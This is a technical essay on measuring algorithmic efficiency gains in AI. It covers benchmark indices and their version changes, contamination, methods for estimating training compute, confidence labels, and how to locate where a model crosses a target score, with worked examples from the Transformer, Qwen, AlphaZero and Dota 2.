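Giving each model a single score loses information about its strengths and weaknesses. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A small model that is excellent at code but poor at everything else gets a low index score, so it sets no record, however little compute it used.

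Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them for long-term trends, because the method scales each to rise at the same pace as the general index. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the general index's single number with four, including one for scientific knowledge and one for agentic work, where a model carries out tasks in many steps. An analyst could set a target on each axis, but each axis would be based on fewer scores.

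The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simply a weighted average of benchmark results. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, has nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories. These average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. (The two don't always match this closely, since Artificial Analysis freezes one component when it adds a model.)

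The average is easy to understand, but it only has a fixed meaning as long as its components stay the same.

### A 65 from 2025 and a 65 from 2026

Artificial Analysis changes the components often, mostly because the best models have mastered the old ones.

| Version | In use | What changed | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | Two tests of agentic work added | 73 |
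| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | Three largely mastered tests replaced | about 50 |
| 4.1.1 | August to September 2026 | New grading models | 63 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Harder command-line and office-work tests | 53 |

The drop from 73 to 50 or below, which VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports, was meant to leave room for future models. In the later drop, Artificial Analysis's score for the same model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 63 in August 2026, when it ranked first, to 51 on version 4.3 about a month later.

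Version 5.0 then removed four more tests in October 2026 and added three, along with a harder version of a physics test. Version 5.0.1 kept the same tests, but Artificial Analysis regraded every model on the physics test. None of the ten tests in version 3.0 remains in its original form.

A score of 65 was well below the best in late 2025, but no model had reached it on version 4.1.1 of the benchmark by August 2026. Suppose an analyst keeps 65 as the target and adds each new model with its current score. A 2026 model as capable as models that scored 65 in 2025 might now score 45. It wouldn't qualify, however little compute it used, so the measured compute needed to reach 65 would stay flat and progress would seem to have stopped.

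Using one version for every model would fix this, but it is hard because the new models have no scores on the old version and most of the old models have none on the new one. Raschka matched 87 models to Artificial Analysis pages, and on 2 November 2026 only 15 of them had a version 5.0 total. Converting scores between versions is also risky. Claude Opus 5 lost 12 points, but weaker models may have lost more or fewer.

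The Epoch index handles this better because Epoch AI refits all the models together, which puts old and new ones on the same scale. Scores still move a little. Epoch AI warns that a model's value can shift when other models or benchmarks enter the fit, and it has replaced its original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one that estimates a range of plausible values for each model. An analyst should therefore take all the scores from one download and give its date. Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023, so the index can't support a long series yet.

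### Contamination and training for the test

Contamination happens when test questions, often with their answers, end up in a model's training data. Developers can also train a model on material that closely resembles a test. Either can raise the score with little or no extra compute. Both lead to an overestimate of progress because they affect later models more, since a model trained before a benchmark came out can't have been trained on it.

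If the compute needed to reach a fixed score truly falls 3-fold a year, it falls 9-fold in two years. If contamination adds 5 points to the later model's score, and doubling compute would also add 5 points, the measured fall is 18-fold, or about 4.2-fold a year.

Hernandez and Brown mostly avoided this problem because they trained nearly all their networks from scratch on the same photographs. Analysts of language models use whatever models developers have trained. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are more aggressively optimised for benchmarks. The compute used to train these models is also easier to estimate, so a dataset restricted to models with known compute may contain a larger share of inflated scores than the field as a whole.

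Private tests, whose questions developers can't see, make scores harder to inflate. Artificial Analysis gave them more weight in September 2026, when it also dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated. But private tests tend to be new, so they usually have no past scores to compare against. Using an index also helps, since inflating one score out of 41 shouldn't change the total much unless a developer trains for many of the tests.

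Not all training of this kind is cheating. If practice on programming tasks makes a model better at programming in general, the gain belongs in the measurement. Researchers can check this by testing whether the advantage remains on new problems of the same kind.

### More than one target

Using only one target score gives one slope and doesn't show whether a nearby target would give the same one. Hernandez and Brown got similar halving times at the AlexNet and ResNet-50 levels, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found very different rates at different levels of the Artificial Analysis index. Analysts should report the results for every level they tried, since otherwise they can pick the result they prefer.

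Measurements at different target scores are not independent, though. If a model counts for every target it meets or exceeds, one good low-compute model can set the lowest-compute record at the highest target it reaches and at every target below.

The alternative is to count only models within a band, say from 70 to 75, which can change the result substantially. Suppose that nobody had published W, one of the made-up models W to Z in the definition of fixed-score compute. With a minimum of 70, the series starts with X, which scored 80 and used 400 units of compute, and then falls 20-fold when Y reaches 72 with 20 units. Much of that fall occurs because X's compute produced a higher score. With a band from 70 to 75, X doesn't count, so the series starts with Y and there is no fall.

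A band can also give the absurd result that a harder target appears to need less compute than an easier one. If a later model scores 82 with 10 units, a score of 70 takes at most 10 units by the minimum rule but still takes 20 by the band rule. The minimum is the right rule for fixed-score compute as defined here, provided that the analyst can correct for models like X that overshoot the target.

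The cutoff for a target score can be arbitrary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the company's website rounds this to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the unrounded scores, so the model did not count in the group at 50.

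## Reconstructing training compute from published papers

Once an analyst has chosen a benchmark and a target score, they need a training compute figure for every model that reaches the target, but few papers report one. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate it, either by counting the arithmetic operations the training run required or by working out how many the chips performed in the time they ran. Epoch AI's 2022 guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, explains both methods. *Estimation*, the current documentation of Epoch AI's model database, also includes both and gives preference to counting operations whenever a paper provides enough detail.

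### Counting operations

Most of the parameters in a neural network are weights, and each weight links one input of a layer to one output. When an example passes through the network, the software multiplies the input by the weight and adds the result to a running sum for that output, which takes 2 FLOP per weight.

The backward pass needs two more calculations of the same size. Write the layer as y = Wx, where x is the input, y is the output and W is the table of weights. The backward pass arrives at this layer with a list g, which holds the effect on the error of a small change in each entry of y. From g the software calculates

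- the effect of each entry of x on the error, which is Wᵀg and which the layer below needs for its own backward pass;
- the effect of each weight on the error, which is one entry of g times one entry of x, added to the totals from the other examples in the batch.

Each of these takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass therefore costs 4 FLOP per weight, twice as much as the forward pass, and the whole step costs three times the forward pass:

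training compute = 3 × FLOP per forward pass × examples × epochs

In a language model the examples are tokens, and in a dense transformer (the standard design, in which every weight takes part in processing every token) the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The formula then becomes the rule that Ho and colleagues use:

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats.

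The rule leaves out three details. Training also updates the weights, but only once per batch, so the update adds very little compute when a batch holds thousands of examples. The first layer has no layer below it, so its backward pass takes only about as much compute as its forward pass. Word embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers, count as parameters but need only a lookup.

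The biggest omission from 6ND is usually attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others in its sequence. The comparisons themselves use no parameters. For a standard layer of width d (the number of values representing each token) and sequences of L tokens, the layer formulas in Epoch AI's documentation give about 24d² FLOP per token for the work that involves parameters and about 4Ld for the comparisons. The omitted compute is therefore L/(6d) of the 6ND estimate. That is 0.3% for 20-token sentences and a width of 1,024, but as much as two-thirds for 8,192-token sequences and a width of 2,048. The rule is least accurate for small models trained on long sequences, and small models set many of the records.

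In convolutional networks, the kind most of the ImageNet models used, parameters are a poor guide to operations because the network applies the same small filter at every position in the image. The rule there is 2 FLOP per connection. The second layer of PyTorch's AlexNet has 192 filters with 5 × 5 × 64 weights each, and it applies them at 27 × 27 positions:

192 × 1,600 × 729 = 224 million multiply-adds

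The same sum over all eight layers gives about 714 million multiply-adds per image, or 1.43 gigaFLOP. Doubling the network's 61 million parameters would give 0.12 gigaFLOP, which is 12 times too low.

The 1.43 gigaFLOP figure for AlexNet is about twice Hernandez and Brown's because they counted each multiply-add as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two because chip makers do so when they advertise peak speeds.

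### Counting chips and hours

The second method needs no knowledge of the network:

training compute = chips × time × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved. Epoch AI's example is Image GPT, a model from OpenAI that generates pictures pixel by pixel. OpenAI's blog post gives the training time as roughly 2,500 V100-days, which means 2,500 days' work for one of Nvidia's V100 chips. A V100 can reach 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second, and there are 86,400 seconds in a day. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak, training took

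2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the first number and the name of the chip. The utilisation is an assumption, and so is the choice of peak speed, because a V100 has several.

Chips can store a number in 32 bits or, less precisely, in 16, and they calculate much faster with 16. The 125 × 10¹² figure is for 16-bit numbers on special circuits called tensor cores. Epoch AI's guide lists the average peak speeds of the hardware researchers used each year. The 16-bit speed was about 12 times the 32-bit speed in 2018 and about 6 times in 2021. When a paper doesn't name the format, the guide suggests assuming 32 bits for work before 2019 and 16 bits for large models from companies, which have engineers to tune their runs. Academic work is more likely to follow the software's defaults. Some PhD students who were asked for the guide how they optimised their training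 said, roughly, that they just started the run and waited.

Utilisation is below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and no workload divides perfectly among them. Epoch AI measured utilisation of 30% to 75% on single chips running various convolutional networks. For large language models, the guide cites 25% for GPT-3, 43% to 52% for a team that tried to maximise it, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. A developer who makes little effort might get 10%. The guide recommends assuming 30% for language models and 40% for other networks, and the current documentation gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs.

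Assuming 30% utilisation for a run that achieved 56.5% gives a compute estimate 1.9 times too low. Utilisation has also tended to rise as software improves, so assuming 30% for every year would underestimate the compute used by later models, and some of the apparent progress in algorithms would actually come from better use of chips.

### The original Transformer by both methods

*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, gives enough detail for both methods. Its larger translation model has six encoder layers to process the source sentence and six decoder layers to produce the translation. The model represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers and has 16 parallel heads in each attention sublayer. The layer formulas and vocabulary size in the table come from Epoch AI's worked example.

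| Part of the network | Number | FLOP per token, forward pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sublayers | 18 | 8.47 million | 152 million |
| Feed-forward sublayers | 12 | 16.8 million | 201 million |
| Final layer | 1 | 61 million | 61 million |

A forward pass takes about 415 million FLOP per token. Google's researchers used batches of 25,000 tokens for 300,000 steps, or 7.5 billion tokens, so training took

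3 × 415 × 10⁶ × 7.5 × 10⁹ = 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The 6ND rule gives nearly the same answer. The model has 213 million parameters, and 6 × 213 × 10⁶ × 7.5 × 10⁹ is 9.6 × 10¹⁸.

Epoch AI's total for this model is lower, at 7.0 × 10¹⁸, because it enters 64 as the size of each attention head's input. Each head produces 64 numbers but takes in all 1,024. As a check, Epoch AI adds up the parameters in the same way and gets about 213 million. The check doesn't reveal the error because a second one offsets it. Epoch AI counts two separate embedding tables, with 62 million parameters between them, although the model reuses the final layer's weights for its embeddings.

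Now the hardware. Google trained the model on eight Nvidia P100 chips for 3.5 days, and the paper puts each chip's speed at 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which is close to its peak:

8 × 3.5 × 86,400 × 9.5 × 10¹² = 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The paper lists this as the model's training compute, with no reduction for utilisation. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the figure would be 6.9 × 10¹⁸ to 1.1 × 10¹⁹.

The layer count and Epoch AI's lower count both fall inside that range. They imply utilisations of 41% and 30%, which are equally believable, so the hardware check can't distinguish a correct count from one that is a quarter too low, though it can catch bigger mistakes. The paper's own 2.3 × 10¹⁹ is about 2.5 times the layer count, and copying it into a dataset of counted models would greatly overstate the Transformer's training compute.

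Epoch AI made the same comparison for a few other models and found that the two methods' estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This agreement is reassuring, although models with enough published detail to use both methods are presumably better documented than most.

### Two Qwen models

Modern language models are often easier to count than the Transformer, provided that the developer gives the parameters and the number of training tokens. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens:

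6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² = 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including 10% added for post-training, which is probably too much. Epoch AI lists 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The difference of about 10% hardly matters here, though some later models use much more post-training.

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many parallel parts, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. N in the formula therefore has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active, and its name includes both numbers.

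The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that this model took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, 11 times less than Qwen2.5-72B, which it outperforms. Alibaba released it about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. Using total instead of active parameters would raise the estimate to about 7.8 × 10²⁴ and eliminate nearly all of the reduction in compute.

Using a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count instead of its active count overstates its training compute. Developers adopted these designs widely only in recent years, so the mistake mostly affects later models in a series. It makes the compute needed to reach a fixed score appear to fall more slowly than it did.

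### How large the errors are

| Mistake | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Counting a multiply-add as one FLOP | 2 times too low |
| Leaving out the backward pass | 3 times too low |
| Counting the dataset once when training repeated it | too low by the number of epochs |
| Assuming 30% utilisation when the run achieved 50% | 1.7 times too low |
| Using the 16-bit chip speed for a 32-bit run | roughly 6 to 12 times too high |
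| Using total parameters for Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 10 times too high |

The first two mistakes cancel out, as in the ImageNet study, unless the figures come from different sources. If an analyst took AlexNet's total from Hernandez and Brown and a later network's total from a source that counts each multiply-add as two operations, the measured gain would be half the true one.

Missing epoch counts are worse because they vary from model to model. A paper may give the size of its dataset but not the number of training passes over it. If an ImageNet network trained for 90 epochs, an estimate that assumes a single pass would be 90 times too low. The best remedy is to look for the number of steps and the batch size, which the Transformer paper gives, since their product includes repeated passes over the data.

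Sometimes a paper leaves out both the precision and the kind of circuit. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports one week of training on one V100 but gives neither detail, and Epoch AI says these details could change the compute by a factor of 4. When a paper doesn't even name the chip, Epoch AI's guide uses the average speed of the chips that researchers used that year.

Epoch AI does not adjust FLOP counts for precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. A developer who switches to 16 bits may train several times faster for the same money, but the compute figure stays the same. This suits a measurement meant to exclude hardware gains, although someone who trains successfully at lower precision has arguably improved the algorithm too.

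Profilers are software tools that count operations automatically, but Epoch AI found that they often over- or undercount, and that some skip operations they don't recognise. The ones it tried worked for the forward pass but failed on full training runs.

Calculating compute by hand can also introduce errors. The guide estimates 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a made-up network that processes sequences of images. Its table of formulas multiplies a convolutional layer's compute by the filter's area and the image's area, but the worked example uses the image's area twice and leaves out the filter. For images of 400 × 400 and filters of 5 × 5, this overstates the layer's compute by a factor of 160,000 / 25 = 6,400. With the correct formula, the layer is a small part of the total, which falls to about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, around 700 times less. The formula table in the current documentation contains the same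 error. The example doesn't distort any trend because the network was never trained, but an analyst who used the formula for a real network would greatly overestimate its compute.

### Confidence labels

Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models in June 2026, according to its *Inclusion*. Each record has a label for how uncertain its figures are. The current definition of these labels, which uses 90% intervals, dates from June 2024, according to the *Changelog*.

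| Label | True value should lie within | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | The developer reports the compute, or only the utilisation is missing |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | Several details are missing, as with MedBERT |
| Speculative | a factor of about 30 | The estimate rests on guesses or leaks about chips and training time |

Epoch AI says that some Speculative entries are based on benchmark scores, or on vague statements such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

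The confidence label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model can therefore have a precise compute figure but a poor label because its dataset size is unknown. An analyst who keeps only Confident records discards some good compute figures.

Comparisons between models are very uncertain even when both compute estimates are labeled Confident. Suppose the two estimates have independent errors and each is equally likely to be too high or too low. The 90% interval for their ratio is then a factor of about 3^√2, or 4.7, in either direction. If the compute needed for some score really fell 9-fold in two years, or 3-fold per year, the comparison could show anything from a 1.9-fold to a 43-fold fall, which is 1.4-fold to 6.5-fold per year.

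The intervals also can't cover unnoticed mistakes. Epoch AI treats figures that developers report directly as Confident, with little room for error, but the training compute reported in the Transformer paper is about 2.5 times the operation count. That difference is still within a factor of 3, though the error from a misread parameter count might not be.

### Models whose makers publish nothing

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies produced 87 by themselves. It also finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute is among the subjects companies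 disclose least about.

Neither counting method works directly on such models. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which has 33 entries, contains several workarounds.

Training compute can be estimated from statements about cost. Dividing the budget by the price of chip time gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI infers a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lists 3.4 × 10²⁵ as its estimate. For GPT-4, second-hand reports of the chips used and the training time give an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

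Developers sometimes report a model's training compute relative to that of another company's model. Inflection, a start-up, said that its Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10²⁵, the figure Inflection had reported for its earlier and weaker Inflection-2, reasoning that the better model must have used at least as much. That may be true, but it rules out by assumption the algorithmic progress an analyst is trying to measure, which would let a company train a better model with less compute.

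When there are no such statements, Epoch AI works backwards from benchmark scores. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the scores of models with known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the compute.
3. Read off the compute at which each curve gives the closed model's score.
4. Take the median across the benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested how well training compute can be estimated from benchmark scores by hiding the known figures for some models and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the counted figure. For DeepSeek-V2, an unusually compute-efficient mixture-of-experts model, it gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

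Errors like the one for DeepSeek are expected because the curves describe how much compute a typical reference model needs to reach a score. A model with better algorithms needs less, so the estimate for it is too high.

This problem makes the estimates unusable for measuring fixed-score compute. If a 2023 model and a 2025 model both score 50% on a benchmark, and an analyst estimates their training compute from the same curve of score against compute, both models get the same estimate. The measured progress is then zero, regardless of how much compute each model used. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study the relationship between benchmarks and compute, and its database records the estimation method, so analysts can filter them out.

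Eight of the 33 models have no training compute figure. They include OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. They score higher partly because they use more compute when answering, so their scores are a poor guide to their training compute. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro has no figure because it came out later than the models on the curves, and Epoch AI expected better algorithms to make any estimate too high.

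### How many recent models are usable

A full count of notable models with compute figures is hard to find for 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives one for 2023, when 44 of the 70 notable base models (63%) had a compute figure. Base models are those with their own main training run, so variants built on them aren't counted separately. By extending trends since 2010, the paper projects 61 of 88 for 2025, but a rising share is hard to reconcile with the drop in disclosure.

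In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute matched Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis index. No model in that data scored 35 or more before January 2025, and 33 models with some kind of compute estimate have done so since. The estimates for 30 of them were rated Confident or Likely, including 18 rated Confident. The count is partial and includes few closed models, and not all 33 would qualify as notable in Epoch AI's sense.

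The number of models with compute estimates falls quickly as scores rise. Only five models scoring 60 or more had any estimate, and only two had a Confident one, so there is very little data to support a target at that level.

### Two wrong entries

Early versions of the same analysis used Epoch AI's compute figures unchanged and gave rates of catch-up progress as high as 200 times less compute a year, a halving time of 1.6 months. These rates were so high mainly because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, which also handles images and sound, and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, a small multilingual model. After the Machine Intelligence Research Institute checked the models that set the trend and corrected the figures that were clearly wrong, the rate fell to 16 to 60 times less compute a year.

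The method keeps only the model with the least training compute at each score, so an estimate that is too low becomes part of the trend. Two such errors among roughly 80 to 90 records can distort the trend even if the rest were compiled carefully.

The damage also depends on the time span. If an analyst calculates the rate from the first and last records, T years apart, and the last figure is too low by a factor of e, the yearly factor comes out too high by

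e^(1/T)

Over the seven years of the ImageNet series, a threefold error in the last model's training compute multiplies the yearly factor by only 1.17. Many of the language-model series in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's data are less than a year long. Over 0.7 years, the same error multiplies the yearly factor by 4.8, turning a true factor of 16 into 77. Epoch AI's margin of error for a Confident record allows for a threefold error.

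Dividing a compute figure by 6N, where N is the number of parameters, gives the implied number of training tokens, which is a quick way to find likely errors. For a dense model with 8 billion parameters, an entry of 10²¹ FLOP would mean about 21 billion training tokens. That is about a thousandth of what Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-72B, and too few for a capable general model, so the analyst should recheck the paper. For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, because using the total would make a correct entry look about ten times too low.

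## Finding the point at which a model crosses the target

Papers usually report a model's final score, and compute estimates usually cover the whole training run. Most models that pass a target finish well above it, so these estimates overstate the compute they needed to reach it.

ResNet-50 passed AlexNet's accuracy after 8 of its 90 epochs, so counting the full run would make the compute it needed to match AlexNet look 11 times too high. If Hernandez and Brown had counted 90 epochs for every network, EfficientNet-b0 would have appeared to need half as much compute as AlexNet, and ShuffleNet, the best network, 5.5 times less. They would have reported a 5.5-fold gain over seven years instead of 44-fold.

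An analyst can locate the crossing point in four ways, from most to least reliable:

1. Retrain the model and read the crossing point off its learning curve.
2. Ask the developers for the learning curve of the original run.
3. Interpolate between the scores of a larger and a smaller model from the same family.
4. Use the compute of the whole run as an upper limit.

### Reading a learning curve

Retraining lets the analyst test every model in the same way and as often as necessary. The resulting curve of accuracy against compute also shows how much compute the model needed to reach each target. In Hernandez and Brown's plot of accuracy against FLOP, GoogLeNet's curve lay above AlexNet's at every amount of compute, and ResNet-50's lay above VGG-11's. The ranking of two networks depends on the target only if their curves cross.

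How precisely the crossing point can be located depends on how often the model was tested. Hernandez and Brown list whole numbers of epochs, which suggests one test per epoch. If so, EfficientNet-b0 reached the target between the end of its third epoch and the end of its fourth. Its compute was then between 4.5 and 6.0 petaFLOP, and the gain over AlexNet was between 44-fold and 59-fold. Rounding up to whole epochs makes models that need few epochs look slower than they are, and these are mostly the later models.

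The logged quantity may also differ from the target. Developers often track the loss during training and run the benchmark only at the end, but the loss can get worse while the benchmark score improves. *Attention Is All You Need* reports that label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of its answers, worsened the Transformer's perplexity but improved its translations.

The main obstacle is compute. A full ResNet-50 training run takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Repeating the training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B would take about six million times as much, so an analyst who wants the learning curve of a large language model has to get it from the developer.

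### Four comparisons in translation and games

Hernandez and Brown found where a model crossed the target for translation. Niki Parmar, one of the Transformer's creators, gave them points from its learning curves. They made similar calculations for Go and the video game Dota 2.

| Earlier and later system | Ratio of whole runs | Share of later run before crossing | Reported gain | Period | Halving time |
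|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, Transformer (base) | 12 | 20% | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT, Transformer (big) | 6 | 68% | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 4.4 | 56% | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five, Rerun | 5 | unknown | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

Seq2Seq is a translation system from 2014. Its target score was 34.8 BLEU on a standard English-to-French test, where BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The smaller Transformer finished at 38.1 and passed 34.8 about a fifth of the way through its run:

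4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) = 61

The crossing point accounts for a factor of 5 here, which is a rough number. The gain would be 81-fold if the true share were 15% and 48-fold if it were 25%.

The figure for Seq2Seq, 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, is much larger than the estimates in OpenAI's earlier analysis of training compute, which were 7.3 × 10¹⁸ from the operation count and 8.1 × 10¹⁸ from chip time. The public list of records labels the larger figure as the compute of an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions the system combines. The ensemble presumably had five networks, since the figure is about five times the chip-time estimate. If the ensemble produced the target score, the comparison with the Transformer should count all five networks, because a single network used only a fifth of the compute behind that score.

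The two sides of the ratio still assume different chip speeds, 33% of peak in OpenAI's chip-time estimate for Seq2Seq and nearly full speed in the Transformer figure. If both ran at 33%, the smaller Transformer's training run took 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the gain is about 180-fold, which shortens the halving time from 6 months to just under 5. OpenAI's earlier analysis supports the lower FLOP figure, since it estimates 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the larger Transformer, a third of what the Transformer's creators reported.

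GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, scored 39.92 on the same test, and the larger Transformer passed that level 68% of the way through its run:

1.4 × 10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) = 9

Hernandez and Brown's appendix attributes the 68% to the base model, but that must be a slip, since the base model never reached 39.92. Both compute figures come from *Attention Is All You Need*, but they may have the same mismatch. The paper rates the K80 chips that GNMT used at 2.8 trillion operations a second, a third of the peak that OpenAI gives, and rates its own chips at nearly their full peak. That would make the 9-fold gain too small by a factor of about three. The two sources may also count a K80 differently, because each card holds two processors.

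Papers sometimes report how long a model took to match an earlier result, which gives the crossing point in time rather than compute. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a system that matched the Transformer's English-to-German accuracy in under 5 hours on 8 chips, whereas the larger Transformer had trained for 3.5 days on the same number. The newer system was more than 16 times faster, but part of the speed-up came from lower-precision arithmetic, which doesn't reduce the number of FLOPs.

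### Go and Dota 2

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are programs from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against themselves. AlphaZero needed 4.4 times less compute for its whole run, according to OpenAI's estimates, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

That crossing point is hard to locate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the finished AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. If AlphaZero drew level at step 390,000, the remaining 310,000 steps took it only from 50 wins in 100 to 60. When the curve is this flat, a small error in measuring strength moves the crossing a long way. A crossing at step 300,000 would give a 10-fold gain, and one at step 500,000 a 6-fold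 gain.

AlphaGo Zero also has more than one version. Silver and colleagues mention in a footnote that DeepMind eventually trained it for far longer than three days, and that they did not repeat the longer training. OpenAI's published calculations don't cover either Go program, so it isn't clear which version the 4.4 refers to. If it refers to the longer run and the 390,000 steps refer to the three-day version, the ratio compares the compute of a strong player with the skill of a weaker one, so the gain is too high.

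The Dota 2 figure uses the compute of a whole training run instead of the compute up to the crossing point. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five for ten months, during which it beat the world champions, and then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the compute at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five and 150 ± 5 for Rerun, or about 6.7 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a ratio of 5.1. But Rerun eventually won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, so it had passed the target before training ended, and its total compute is only an upper limit on what it needed to get there.

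This makes the gain look too small, but a larger problem with the baseline makes the gain look too big. While OpenAI Five was training, the game's publisher changed the rules and OpenAI changed the network's design. To avoid starting again, the team performed what it called surgery more than twenty times, transferring the trained parameters into each new version. Rerun trained only on the final version of the game with the final design. Some of the difference in compute is therefore compute spent learning a game that kept changing, and Hernandez and Brown say that this part is hard to estimate.

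Berner and colleagues also say they could not have trained Rerun at the start of the project, because they learned its settings from the first run.

In Go and Dota 2, the earlier and later systems for each game came from the same organisation, which could draw on its own code, settings and knowledge of what had gone wrong. Any team that repeats a difficult project can expect to use less compute the second time. In image recognition, the records came from many groups over seven years, including 31 months in which nobody beat GoogLeNet. A comparison over a few months includes no such lull, partly because people make these comparisons when they have a large gain to report. Hernandez and Brown place the Go and Dota 2 results in a different regime from the image and translation results.

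Over short periods, the halving time also depends heavily on which publication date is used. DeepMind released its first AlphaZero paper two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper and a journal version a year later. An 8-fold reduction in compute gives a halving time of 4 months if it took a year and about 20 days if it took two months.

### Interpolating between model sizes

Developers often train several sizes of a model with the same recipe. If one size finishes below the target and another above it, the analyst can estimate the compute that a size in between would have needed. Scores tend to rise by a constant amount each time compute doubles, at least in the middle of the scale, so the interpolation uses the logarithm of compute. For a target s between scores s₁ and s₂, with compute C₁ and C₂,

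C = C₁ × (C₂ / C₁)^p, where p = (s − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

The two Transformers are models of text trained on the same data, and they fall on either side of GNMT's score. The base model scored 38.1 with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the big one 41.8 with 2.3 × 10¹⁹. For a target of 39.92,

p = (39.92 − 38.1) / (41.8 − 38.1) = 0.49

C = 3.3 × 10¹⁸ × 7.0^0.49 = 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Interpolation gives a 16-fold gain over GNMT, compared with 9-fold from the larger model's learning curve. The difference is plausible because the learning curve describes a large model stopped partway through training, while the interpolation describes a medium-sized model trained to the end.

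The result depends on the score used and the method of interpolation. *Attention Is All You Need* gives the big model's score as 41.8 in a table and 41.0 in the text. Using 41.0 raises the compute to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and lowers the gain to 12.5. Interpolating on compute instead of its logarithm gives 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a gain of 11. The big model also trained for three times as many steps as the other model, so they differ in more than size.

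Often every published size is above the target, and the analyst has to extrapolate downwards using a slope from other models. Ho, Denain and colleagues provide slopes for three generations of Meta's Llama language models. They fit

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

within each generation, where b stands for the quality of the methods. If a model overshoots the target by d points, its compute should be divided by e^(d/k). The slopes k are 0.18 for the first Llama generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

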